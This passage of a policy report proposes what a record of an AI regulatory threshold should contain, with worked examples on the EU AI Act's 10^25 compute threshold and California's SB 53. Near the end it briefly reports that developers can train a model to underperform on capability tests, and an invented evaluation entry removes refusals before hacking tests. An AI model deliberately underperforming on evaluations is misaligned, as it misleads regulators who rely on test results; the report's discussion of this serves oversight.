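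The governments could replace the protocol by a unanimous vote. A record from 1991 would show whether slower growth had removed the original reason for the 3 percent ceiling, though not what the ceiling should be now. There is also a reasonable case for keeping an arbitrary ceiling that everyone knows, since governments would probably argue endlessly over a new one, but that case would apply equally to any other well-known figure.

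### Four recurring defects

The same weaknesses appear in these disputes and in the AI thresholds.

| Defect | Example from these disputes | Example from AI thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| No link from the evidence to the number | Most of OSHA's evidence on benzene concerned exposures above the old limit | EU legislators explained why they used training compute, but not why they chose 10^25 |
| Neighbouring values not considered | The FCC did not explain why 40 percent of channels was better than 30 or 50 | President Biden's order did not compare 10^26 with 10^25 |
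| Inconsistent counting | The FCC counted newspapers and cable as "voices" in one rule but not in another | California counts fine-tuning, while a recital of the EU's AI Act also counts the generation of synthetic data |
| Stale data | The FCC's data on the survival of channels ended seven years before its 2008 rule | The Commerce Department's estimate that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds dates from 2024 |

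A missing link between the evidence and the number is the hardest defect for a reviewer to repair, because even excellent evidence may support a different number. Regulators can avoid the second defect without examining every possible value. Williams asked about 30 and 50 percent, not 39 and 41, and the EPA needed only four options to show how costs and benefits changed with the arsenic limit. For a compute threshold, regulators could reasonably compare 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 10^26.

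Inconsistent counting is easy to miss because the number stays the same. The cable cap was still "30 percent" after the FCC changed the total used to calculate it. Likewise, two laws with a threshold of 10^26 can cover different models if one counts computation that the other leaves out.

Old data can still be reliable. OSHA based much of its 1987 estimate on people who had worked with benzene in the 1940s, which was reasonable because benzene's effects on the human body hadn't changed. The television market, however, had changed a great deal in seven years. Evidence about which AI models are dangerous, or how many companies can build them, goes out of date even faster.

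## What should the record of a threshold contain?

Regulators can avoid all four defects with a record of a few pages if they write it while they still remember why they chose the number. Heim and Koessler list five questions that anyone regulating advanced AI models must answer: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what to measure in those models, at what value the danger starts, and what companies whose models exceed that value must do. The record should also tell a reviewer what the drafters believed at the time, who disagreed with them, and what they thought would justify a change.

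### Eleven fields

| Field | Question it lets a reviewer answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Is the threshold achieving what the drafters wanted? |
| Measure, and why the drafters preferred it | Does this quantity still track what they cared about? |
| Values considered, including neighbours | Would a nearby number have worked as well? |
| Evidence and its cut-off date | What have researchers learned since? |
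| Assumptions | Which of the drafters' beliefs have turned out false? |
| Expected coverage | Does the rule still apply to roughly the group they had in mind? |
| Cost of each kind of error | Were they more worried about covering harmless models or missing dangerous ones? |
| Who proposed what | Whose files should the reviewer ask for next? |
| Dissent | Did anyone predict the problem that has now appeared? |
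| Bargains | Which parts of the rule never depended on evidence? |
| Conditions for reopening | Has anything happened that the drafters said should lead to a review? |

The purpose has to be specific enough for a reviewer to tell whether the threshold achieves it. A reviewer could check a threshold against "making sure somebody tests every model as capable as GPT-4 for help with biological weapons", but "managing systemic risk" is too vague. A specific purpose also narrows the choice of measure. Bommasani and colleagues suggest staff numbers or revenue if lawmakers want to protect start-ups, test results if they want to prevent misuse, and a measure of impact, such as the number of users, if they fear large-scale disruption. If a law has all three aims, a reviewer can't tell from its purpose why the drafters chose compute.

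The drafters should record which alternative measure came closest to being chosen, why they rejected it, and who can check the figure for the measure they chose. Bommasani and colleagues cite New York, where companies decided for themselves whether an earlier AI rule applied to them, and researchers found little sign of compliance.

The same field should also state the rule for what counts toward the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting everything a developer spends on a model, including abandoned attempts and the training of any "teacher" model whose answers it learns from. It would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that the rule doesn't discourage developers from doing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would leave out abandoned attempts.

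Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million but did not include the cost of its teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. The omission may be small, since *Compute-intensive models*, a public table from the research group Epoch AI, puts R1's additional training at about 13 percent of the computation used for V3. Outsiders who estimate V3's compute from its size can make a much larger mistake. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Counting all of them gives about 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold, instead of the 3.3 × 10^24, well below it, that comes from counting only those in use.

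Heim and Koessler suggest that a regulator should choose 10^25 only after concluding that systems like GPT-4 need regulation, and 10^26 only if it believes that no current model has worrying abilities, even after fine-tuning and other improvements. Drafters who did not believe this about current models had a reason to reject 10^26, and could have recorded that reason in a sentence.

The drafters should also explain why they chose a fixed number over one that rises with the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Its median forecast is that this threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, whereas a fixed threshold would cover a growing number each year. But under a moving threshold, a company can't be sure whether the rule applies until it knows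 how much compute its rivals have used. Either choice is reasonable, but a reviewer who finds 100 models above a fixed threshold needs to know whether the drafters accepted that growth or overlooked it.

The record should include a cut-off date for the evidence and a saved copy of it, because public estimates change. In early 2025, *Compute-intensive models* put xAI's Grok 3 at 4.64 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI later gave 3.5 × 10^26. A reviewer who looked up only the newer figure might think drafters who had used the older one were careless. Epoch AI's database is a reasonable template for this part of the record, since it has notes on its figures with the supporting evidence and a confidence rating.

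The main assumption behind a compute threshold has three parts. Heim and Koessler explain that more training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, that fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and that more capability tends to mean more risk. The drafters should record these separately, because one can fail while the others hold. Better safeguards, for example, could weaken the connection between capability and risk without affecting the first two. It also helps to record how long the assumptions are expected to last. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, listed four requirements for its method before describing it, including that the method should remain relevant for about two years.

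The record should state how many models and how many companies the threshold was expected to cover. Both counts should show uncertain cases separately, because developers often keep their compute secret. For *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) searched benchmark rankings, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English. They found 81 models trained with more than 10^23 operations and another 86 that might have been. They also warned that companies may have built large models without announcing them. Even a perfect count of models above a threshold would differ from the number a law covers, since some models are available only in other countries and others may be too specialised to qualify.

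The drafters should record, at least roughly, how serious it would be to label too many models as risky and how serious it would be to label too few. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, warns against both errors, but that warning applies to any threshold and doesn't explain why the drafters chose a particular one. A reviewer needs to know which error they thought worse and by roughly how much.

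The fields on proposals, dissent and bargains can be short. For each proposal, it is usually enough to name the institution or delegation behind it. For dissent, the drafters should state the objection in terms its author would accept, then give their own answer. A bargain can be recorded in a sentence such as "we accepted this number in return for a longer deadline". Without that sentence, a reviewer might search for weeks for a scientific reason that doesn't exist.

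The conditions for reopening should be events that an outsider could observe, and the drafters should say whether each one supports raising or lowering the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues say policymakers need a way to replace the measure as well as the value, so at least one condition should concern whether compute is still a useful proxy.

### Methods borrowed from other fields

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has to summarise thousands of studies without making weak findings sound as firm as strong ones. Under its guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among sources as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to judge their confidence in the finding, and explain that judgment in a "traceable account" in the main report, which the summary cites. Drafters of an AI threshold could likewise express high confidence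 that larger training runs generally produce more capable models, and low confidence that dangerous abilities appear near 10^25 operations. Rating the claims separately would stop them from using good evidence for the first to support the second.

The record should give more detail about individual numbers. Funtowicz and Ravetz, two philosophers of science, proposed a notation called NUSAP in 1990. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are the value, its unit of measurement and its margin of error, which scientists normally report. The assessment is an overall judgment of reliability. The pedigree describes the process that produced the number, usually with scores from 0 to 4 for things such as the quality of the data, the rigour of the method and whether anyone has checked the result independently.

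An estimate for Doubao-pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, shows why the pedigree is useful. *Compute-intensive models* multiplies 500 billion parameters by 8.35 trillion tokens and by six, a standard method that gives 2.5 × 10^25 operations. But the parameter count is speculative, and the amount of data is a guess based on the reported size of ByteDance's collection, so the table marks the entry "Speculative". On another page, Epoch AI labels the same estimate "High-precision" because it comes from a parameter count and a dataset size. Both labels make sense, since "Speculative" describes the inputs and "High-precision" describes the method. In NUSAP, the estimate might score 3 for method and 1 for data, and a regulator would see that the estimate shouldn't decide a close case.

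Medical guideline panels often use "evidence to decision" tables from GRADE, an international working group. Each row contains a question, such as how large the benefits are, how certain the evidence is, what the treatment costs, or whether patients would accept it. One column contains the panel's judgment, another the research evidence, and a third other considerations. For a compute threshold, the evidence might be that three companies have models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the judgment that a new regulator can supervise three companies. Critics could then dispute the judgment without disputing the count. GRADE also discourages strong recommendations based on weak evidence, apart from a few situations such as a life-threatening emergency. By analogy, regulators with weak evidence should generally attach lighter duties to a threshold or explain why they can't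 wait for stronger evidence.

American agencies use Circular A-4, guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. (President Trump restored the 2003 version in 2025.) It tells them to compare their preferred option with at least one stricter and one looser option where possible, as the EPA did for arsenic. When they can't put a value on a benefit, they can calculate how large it would have to be to justify the cost. For a rule that might prevent a disaster, the calculation is simple:

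break-even reduction in yearly risk = yearly cost of the rule ÷ damage from the disaster

A rule that costs €10 million a year and might prevent a €10 billion accident pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of that accident by at least 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in advance, but people can debate whether it is plausible.

Software engineers have the shortest format. In 2011 the programmer Michael Nygard proposed that teams write a page or two about each important design decision, covering the situation, the decision, its status (such as "proposed" or "accepted") and its consequences, including the bad ones. If a team later changes its mind, it keeps the old page, marks it "superseded" and writes a new one, so a programmer who joins years later can read the pages in order. Software teams can usually reverse a decision more easily than a legislature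 can, so a threshold record needs more about evidence and alternatives than fits in a page or two.

Using all five methods in full would produce a document that few people would finish reading. A sensible compromise is to follow Nygard's format, compare options as Circular A-4 requires, and use NUSAP only for the two or three numbers that determine the choice of threshold.

### An invented record for December 2023

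The example below imagines the record that officials negotiating the EU's AI Act could have written when they chose among thresholds of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26. The public papers contain nothing like it, so the delegations, bargain, costs and forecast are invented, but the models are real. Most of the data comes from a 2025 table in *Compute-intensive models*, and some of the table's estimates rely on information that wasn't available during the negotiations. Its figure for Amazon's Titan, for instance, uses a talk from 2024. The example therefore uses an estimate only if the drafters could have made it by 8 December 2023, and lists other large models as undisclosed.

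The basic estimate again multiplies parameters by training tokens and by six. For Falcon-180B, which an Abu Dhabi research institute released in September 2023, it gives:

6 × 180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10^24

The institute's own paper gives the computation as 43,500 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, so this is also about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. For Google's PaLM 2, the formula gives 7.3 × 10^24, but the inputs come from documents leaked to CNBC.

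The formula doesn't help with GPT-4, because OpenAI did not publish its size. Unconfirmed reports said that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips. At a third of their rated speed, these would reach 10^25 operations in about 45 days:

25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 1/3 × 45 × 86,400 ≈ 10^25

A three-month run would therefore put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25. *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90 percent range of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so even GPT-4 is not certain to exceed 10^25.

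| Threshold | Models above it, from public or leaked information | Probably above it, compute undisclosed | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | None | None | 0 |
| 10^25 | GPT-4; Inflection-2, which is on the line | Gemini Ultra, GPT-4 Turbo | 3 |
| 10^24 | Those above, plus PaLM 2, Falcon-180B, SenseChat, Qwen-72B and XVERSE-65B-2 | Those above, plus Claude 2, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Grok-1 and Amazon Titan | 10 |

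The last row contains 14 models. It leaves out six that *Compute-intensive models* lists as unreleased, four of them versions of Google's original PaLM. The figure of 14 is also a minimum, because the count includes models only down to about 1.2 × 10^24.

| Field | Invented entry, 8 December 2023 |
|---|---|
| Decision and status | More than 10^25 operations. Accepted as an initial threshold. |
| Purpose | To make providers of the most capable general-purpose models test them for large-scale harms and report serious incidents. |
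| Measure | Training compute, because providers can estimate it before training. The runner-up was test scores, but experts do not agree on a test. The count includes fine-tuning. The drafters did not settle whether to count the generation of synthetic data. |
| Values considered | 10^24 covers at least 14 models from 10 developers, 10^25 covers about four from three, and 10^26 covers none. Halving 10^25 would add only PaLM 2. Doubling it would drop Inflection-2 and leave GPT-4 in doubt. |
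| Evidence to 8 December 2023 | The count above. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, published in March, found early signs of dangerous abilities. Confidence that compute tracks capability is high. Confidence that danger begins near 10^25 is low, because it depends mostly on one model. |
| Assumptions | The most capable models will keep using the most compute. Fine-tuning will not soon bring a 10^24 model up to GPT-4's level. Few companies can afford a 10^25 run. |
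| Expected coverage | Three developers now and no more than ten by the end of 2025. |
| Cost of each kind of error | At an assumed €1 million per model, 10^24 would add €10 million a year. This would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a €10 billion accident by one in a thousand. The drafters doubted that it would, since the public had used GPT-3.5 for a year without a known disaster. With 10^26, nobody would have to test GPT-4. |
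| Who proposed what | Delegation A proposed 10^26, Delegation B proposed 10^24, and the chair proposed 10^25. |
| Dissent | Delegation B objected that too few people had tested models below 10^25 to call them safe. The drafters agreed, and let the Commission designate smaller models individually. |
| Bargains | Delegation A accepted 10^25 in return for letting providers argue that their models pose no systemic risk. The drafters chose 10^25 over nearby values because it is a round number. |
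| Conditions for reopening | Consider a higher threshold if it covers more than 15 developers. Consider a lower one, or another measure, if a model below 10^25 matches GPT-4 in tests. |

Critics could use these figures to argue for 10^24. If they think a serious accident would cost €100 billion, covering the ten extra models would be worth the cost even if it cut the yearly risk by only one in ten thousand. They could also point out that a year of GPT-3.5 without disaster is weak evidence about rare accidents. Delegation A could reply that the evidence of danger came mostly from one model, which its developer had already tested voluntarily.

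The third assumption is the weakest. Three months later, Clark estimated that a 10^25 run would cost only about $10 million, and Heim and Koessler, using optimistic chip prices, estimated about $7 million. A drafter who had to write this assumption down would probably have checked it, and might then have expected more than ten developers.

The table also shows a problem with using 10^25 as the threshold. Inflection AI said it had trained Inflection-2 with "~10²⁵ FLOPs", which is too approximate to show whether the model was above the threshold. A threshold of 9 × 10^24 would have resolved the question, but it would have been harder to remember. The same problem arises at 10^24. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 model from Microsoft and Nvidia, falls just below it at about 8.6 × 10^23, according to Epoch AI.

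### What an evaluation requirement needs as well

Once regulators fix the counting rule, different people should calculate about the same figure for training compute. A test score depends much more on who runs the test and how hard they try. A record for an evaluation requirement therefore needs five more fields: the version of the test, the tools and effort allowed, the pass mark, the known weaknesses, and the reason that score should trigger action.

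The record should state which version of a test was used, because developers add and remove questions and a model may have seen the old ones in training. Vanschoren notes that AI Luminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, mixes public and private prompts to make it harder to game. The record should identify the private set without printing it, so that a later reviewer can confirm which prompts the testers used.

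Tools and effort can change a result completely. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a practice computer system on each independent attempt. If testers allow one attempt, it will usually fail. If they allow ten, its chance of succeeding at least once is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent

The record should give the number of attempts the model was allowed, the time limit, the software it could use, and whether testers had fine-tuned it. Heim and Koessler recommend fine-tuning and other improvements during testing to bring out a model's full abilities. If testers skip this, a low score may only mean that the testing was not thorough.

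The record of a pass mark should include the rule for combining scores. Burden and colleagues propose testing a model in four broad areas, including comprehension and logical reasoning, to decide whether it counts as general-purpose. They compare several ways of averaging the results and deliberately leave the numerical threshold open. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three areas and 0.3 in the fourth. The ordinary average is 0.75, the geometric mean is about 0.68, and the harmonic mean, which gives low scores the most weight, is 0.60. With a pass mark of 0.70, this model would count as general-purpose only under the ordinary average.

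Chance also affects the score. A model that solves 20 of 40 tasks has a success rate of 50 percent, but its true rate on similar tasks could plausibly be from about 35 to 65 percent. Regulators who set a pass mark at 50 percent should say what happens to a model that scores 45 percent. They might require a larger test, or set the mark lower to leave a margin of safety.

The drafters can start their record of known weaknesses with Vanschoren's list. Many safety tests cover only a narrow topic, and some contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. A fixed set of questions may miss dangers that nobody foresaw, and a skilled attacker may find ways around the safeguards it tests. A score on a general intelligence test can also mislead, because a model of ordinary overall ability may still be good at one dangerous task. Vanschoren therefore recommends adding "red-teaming", in which human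 experts try to make the model misbehave.

The reason for acting at a particular score is usually the hardest field to fill in, because it has to connect a test with harm in the world. A comparison with people often helps. If professional hackers solve half the tasks, a model that does the same may give an amateur professional help. An invented entry for a hacking test could be quite short:

> Version 2.1 of the test has 40 tasks, 15 of them private. Evaluators first fine-tune the model so that it does not refuse, then give it standard hacking tools and ten four-hour attempts at each task. Extra security measures apply if the model solves 20 tasks, the median for professional testers given two days each. The practice systems have no defenders watching them, so the test probably overstates what the model could do against a well-run company.

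An engineer could repeat this test in 2035, and a critic could argue that the professionals were too few or too skilled to be a good comparison.

Vanschoren would base the systemic-risk label on two triggers, one for general capability and one for harmful behaviour. The most expensive tests would be reserved for models that reach the capability trigger or that companies plan to use in high-risk areas. Regulators who adopt this approach should record why they chose each trigger and what happens to a dangerous model that falls below the capability trigger, since it might never be tested for harmful behaviour.

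### Which fields a minor rule can leave out

Filling in all eleven fields makes sense for a threshold that imposes heavy duties or that legislators can't easily change. For smaller rules, regulators can leave out information that a reviewer could work out later. For example, economists in 2035 will be able to estimate the cost of complying with a rule, probably better than its drafters could, but they won't be able to work out which alternatives the drafters rejected or which facts the drafters had.

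Every record needs to state the threshold's purpose, the measure and its counting rule, the threshold values considered, the dated evidence, the main assumption, any bargain behind the choice and at least one condition for reopening the decision. Expected coverage is also worth recording, because a rough count is easy to make at the time but hard to reconstruct after companies have closed and estimates have changed. The record for a minor rule can omit the list of proposals, the dissent, the consequences of errors and the formal rating of the evidence. The record for an evaluation requirement needs all five of its extra fields, though each can be a single sentence.

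The AI Act's two-week deadline for reporting a model above 10^25 is a minor number of this kind. An invented record for it might read:

> The deadline gives the Commission early notice and providers time to check their figures. It runs from the day a provider knows its model meets the condition. It applies to about three companies. The drafters considered one week and one month. They had no evidence for either as of December 2023, and chose two weeks as a compromise. They assumed that providers track compute during training. The Commission should reconsider the deadline if providers often miss it.

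Regulators can't always predict which thresholds will stay minor. A legislature that borrows a placeholder threshold, as several did with 10^26, should fill in the missing fields in the record itself.

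## How would a later reviewer use the record to revise a threshold?

A reviewer with a good record can revise a threshold in four steps: identify its original purpose, test each recorded assumption against current data, repeat the original reasoning with that data to see whether it gives a different number, and ask whether the purpose should change. The reviewer should keep the last two steps separate. Changing the number to reflect new data updates the existing rule, but changing it to serve a new purpose makes new policy, which officials should defend as new policy, much as *FCC v. Fox* requires of American agencies.

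The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a good test case because it is three years old and the Commission has the power to change it.

### How quickly the frontier moves

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, estimate that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The forecasters behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) use a rate of 4.6. The time a tenfold increase takes is:

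years = log 10 ÷ log (yearly growth)

The largest training runs would grow tenfold in about 20 months at a growth rate of fourfold a year, or in about 17 months at fivefold a year. Over the three years since December 2023, the same rates would make them 64 to 125 times larger.

The growth came from more chips, faster chips and longer training runs, and the number of chips now matters most. Longer runs can't add much more growth, because most already last two to four months and researchers doubt that any will exceed a year. Epoch AI expects the trend to last until around 2030, when the largest cluster would cost about $200 billion, and then to slow as power and chips run short. In its pessimistic scenario, spending levels off at $30 billion. A reviewer should therefore check how much training runs grew instead of relying on a rate from 2025.

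### Recovering the purpose of 10^25

Even Erben and colleagues, experts working for the Commission, had to guess what the number was for. They wrote that it was "likely" meant to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting.

The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is ambiguous. The legislators tied them to the most advanced models, but didn't specify whether that means the most advanced models of 2023 or of the current year. They told the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, which supports the current-year reading. But they also wanted thresholds to be strong predictors of systemic risk, which gives some support to the 2023 reading, because a model doesn't become safer when a more advanced one is released.

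### Testing the assumptions

The negotiators left no list of assumptions, so the table uses the previous section's invented record for December 2023 and sets real evidence beside it.

| Invented entry | Evidence since | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable models will keep using the most compute | Training runs kept growing, though computation after training now adds capability too | Mostly holds |
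| Fine-tuning will not soon bring a 10^24 model up to GPT-4's level | DeepSeek-V3 reached that level with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, mainly through more efficient training | Overtaken |
| Few companies can afford a 10^25 run | At least 12 developers had probably completed or begun one by mid-2025 | Failed |
| No more than ten developers above the threshold by the end of 2025 | The same 12 | Failed narrowly |
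| Consider a higher threshold if it covers more than 15 developers | At least 12 | Unclear |
| Consider a lower threshold or another measure if a model below 10^25 matches GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 did, in December 2024 | Met |

The count of 12 developers comes from Epoch AI's list of 33 publicly disclosed models estimated to have used at least 10^25 operations. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also reached that level. This is the latest detailed public count, but it stops at mid-2025, so the figure for December 2026 is higher. Some of the 12 developers, such as Saudi Aramco, may not offer their models in the EU. The count was still within the range of 5 to 15 providers that the chairs of the code of practice had assumed.

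With this record, a reviewer would have had a reason to reconsider the threshold in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 met the condition for lowering it or using a different measure. Most of the public debate since then, however, has been about raising the threshold.

### Repeating the calculation

If the threshold was supposed to track the most advanced models, it has to rise as fast as the largest training runs. Three years of growth at four- to fivefold a year gives:

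10^25 × 4^3 ≈ 6 × 10^26

10^25 × 5^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27

If it was supposed to cover every model as capable as those at the threshold in 2023, it has to fall as algorithms improve. Using the earlier estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, the result for 36 months is:

10^25 ÷ 2^(36 ÷ 9) ≈ 6 × 10^23

The two answers differ by a factor of a thousand or more, although both start from the same number and cover the same three years. The lower answer is less certain, and becomes 2.5 × 10^24 if the doubling takes 18 months instead of nine. Erben and colleagues consider experiments on algorithmic efficiency at the frontier prohibitively expensive, and ask whether regulators could set aside resources for some targeted ones.

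The danger from a fixed level of capability can also change. Erben and colleagues point out that a risky model can become less risky as society adapts or as other AI models help defend against it. People have used GPT-4 since March 2023, so a reviewer who wants to keep the threshold at a fixed level of danger should first ask whether models like it turned out to be dangerous.

Suppose tests show that serious danger begins with the abilities of a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations in June 2025. Eighteen months later, at one doubling every nine months, the same abilities would take a quarter as much compute:

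4 × 10^26 ÷ 2^(18 ÷ 9) = 10^26

On this invented evidence, the Commission should raise the threshold to 10^26. It might also choose that number as a modest first step in following the frontier. By 2028 the two reasons would require opposite changes, because a threshold based on danger would have to come down as algorithms improved, while one based on the frontier would have to go up again. A reviewer who knew only the number could not tell which change was right.

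### What the Joint Research Centre's experts advised

The study by Erben and colleagues is the most detailed advice the Commission has published on updating the 10^25 threshold. It is one of six studies that the Joint Research Centre obtained from outside experts, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

The paper recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It argues that compute is a poor way to track a fixed level of capability, because algorithms keep improving. It advises raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because the lower threshold would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and regulators can evaluate only a limited number.

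One set of forecasts for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP covers August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026, and ranges from 25 to 2,007 models across the three dates. An office would need very different staff to evaluate 25 models than to evaluate 2,007, so the forecasts are of little use for planning, though they do show that the number could become unmanageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a narrower range of 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028.

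The recommended number fits the study's own target only briefly. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 25 have a numerical estimate, and only two of those exceed 10^26: Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have covered at most ten models in mid-2025, the bottom of the target range, and only if all eight models without an estimate also exceeded it. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have covered 12 to 20.

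The new threshold was meant for the years ahead, but on Epoch AI's median forecast it would have covered the right number of models for roughly a year. Epoch AI projected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

For this reason, how the Commission updates the threshold matters at least as much as the next number. Erben and colleagues compare three methods:

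- **A moving threshold**, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. This needs no new decision each time, but a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. With Grok 3 as the largest run, it would have been about 4.6 × 10^25 in 2025.
- **Reviews at fixed intervals**, with consultation. Developers know when to expect a change, but they can time their projects around it, and a breakthrough may come just after a review.
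- **Continuous assessment by an expert body.** This is the most flexible method, but it takes a lot of permanent staff and can surprise developers.

The paper's summary suggests reviews twice a year, while its main text leans towards continuous assessment. The two can be combined. Either way, reviewers would have to look ahead, because training compute roughly doubles every six months and a threshold meant to last until the next review has to allow for that growth.

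They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower number would bring in many old models. The Commission can instead designate a smaller model individually if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

In a footnote, the authors admit that if they had written the study a year earlier, "our recommendations would likely have been different". During that year, several companies released models trained to reason at length before answering. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1, used about 20 percent of its training compute after the main run, a shift the authors say they would not have expected. A later reviewer can learn from the footnote which development changed their minds. It would be more useful if the authors had also said what they would have recommended before, because a reader can't tell whether the change affects the number, the counting rule or the method of review.

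### Who has to look again, and when

The AI Act and California's SB 53 both require somebody to revisit these numbers.

| Duty | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51(3): the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art | None | No public sign of an amendment |
| AI Act, Article 112: the Commission must evaluate the whole Act | August 2029, then every four years | Not yet due |
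| SB 53: California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions | 1 January 2027, then every year | First report due within four weeks |

Article 51(3) is the strongest of the three because the Commission can change the number itself. But it has no deadline, so the Commission can delay a decision for a long time by concluding that no change is needed yet. Article 112, as adopted in 2024, requires a yearly check of the high-risk list and the banned practices, but it doesn't mention the compute threshold. A review every four years would be far too slow for this number, since training compute growing 4.6-fold a year would increase about 450-fold between reviews.

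The Commission has considered changing the threshold for well over a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that officials would brief national governments on their plans that September. In February 2026, the Commission had a delegated act on the threshold tentatively planned for that year, according to *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to one, although experts and governments had urged it to.

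The rules for these models became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), and the 10^25 threshold was apparently still in place. National officials discussed AI capabilities and incidents at a meeting in November, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not list the threshold among the topics. Even if the Commission adopted a delegated act before the end of the year, Parliament and the Council would normally have at least three months to object.

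California's Department of Technology has a deadline for reviewing the threshold, but only the legislature can change it. The department also has little record to review besides Senator Wiener's letter, which concerned an earlier bill and explained only why the threshold should not be lower. It could check how many models now exceed 10^26 and the results of tests on them, but it would still have to work out for itself what SB 53's threshold was meant to achieve.

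Arnold and Bernardo (2025) had warned about this kind of problem in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to the state's expert group. They noted that the final version of the earlier bill had no way to update its definitions apart from an adjustment for inflation. They proposed a purpose clause to guide later changes, for example one that limits updates to models that are the most advanced in some area *or* that substantially increase a particular risk. Such a clause would stop an agency from extending the law to ordinary chatbots. But because of the "or", the agency could base an update on either capability or risk, and so could move the threshold in either direction.

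### Should the Commission raise, keep or replace 10^25?

The best argument for raising the threshold is that it no longer singles out the most advanced models. GPT-4 is far behind the frontier, yet companies that build similar models today have to notify the Commission and either accept the heavier duties or argue for an exemption. Bertuzzi reported that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the code of practice, is among the experts who support revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut it.

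France and Germany want a higher threshold for a different reason, to reduce the burden on local companies. Epoch AI puts two models from the French company Mistral at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25, so both would fall below a threshold of 10^26. Helping European companies may be a good policy, but it would be a new purpose for the threshold, and the data on training runs can't justify it.

The same is true of the regulator's workload. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is about one person for each model on a list that was already out of date. Erben and colleagues treat this kind of limit as a proper reason to raise the threshold. They are right in practice, though a staff shortage would be a weak legal basis for a delegated act.

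People who would keep 10^25 can argue that a model trained with that much compute is now more capable. At the same nine-month doubling rate, 10^25 operations in December 2026 achieve what would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 in December 2023, more than any model had used at that time. If the legislators were right to worry about GPT-4, they would have more reason to worry about a new model just above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold if evaluations consistently found minimal risk, but the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so enforcement has produced little evidence yet. A stable number also helps companies plan, though it helps less if everyone expects the number to change.

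Other critics would add criteria to the threshold or replace it. Ansari accepts the threshold as a first filter but lists four ways to build a highly capable model below it: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more computation after training. Raising the threshold would make all four easier. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose also counting the people who directly use a model, since a biased model can do widespread harm without being advanced. Arnold and Bernardo would combine compute with capability tests and suggest that regulators could exempt a model that has not contributed to a given risk after months of use.

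Erben and colleagues are more cautious about tests, because developers can train a model to do badly on them and nobody can run them before the model exists. They also see little advantage in a threshold based on training cost, because falling chip prices would be another reason to keep adjusting it.

The argument for raising the threshold is the strongest on the Act's wording, because legislators tied the threshold to the most advanced models and the state of the art. But the argument depends on the Commission's willingness to designate dangerous smaller models individually. The Act lists criteria for doing this, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had put off further work on them by February. If the Commission raises the threshold before finishing that work, DeepSeek-V3 and similar models will remain outside the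 presumption, many larger models will also fall outside it, and officials will have little guidance on which of them to designate.

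## How can the record be kept complete, honest and readable for decades?

A reviewer can repeat the drafters' reasoning only if the drafters wrote it down at the time, kept all of it, and stored it where others can find and open it. Records often fall short of this without anyone intending to deceive, and most of the safeguards work only if officials apply them by the day of the decision.

### Late and selective files

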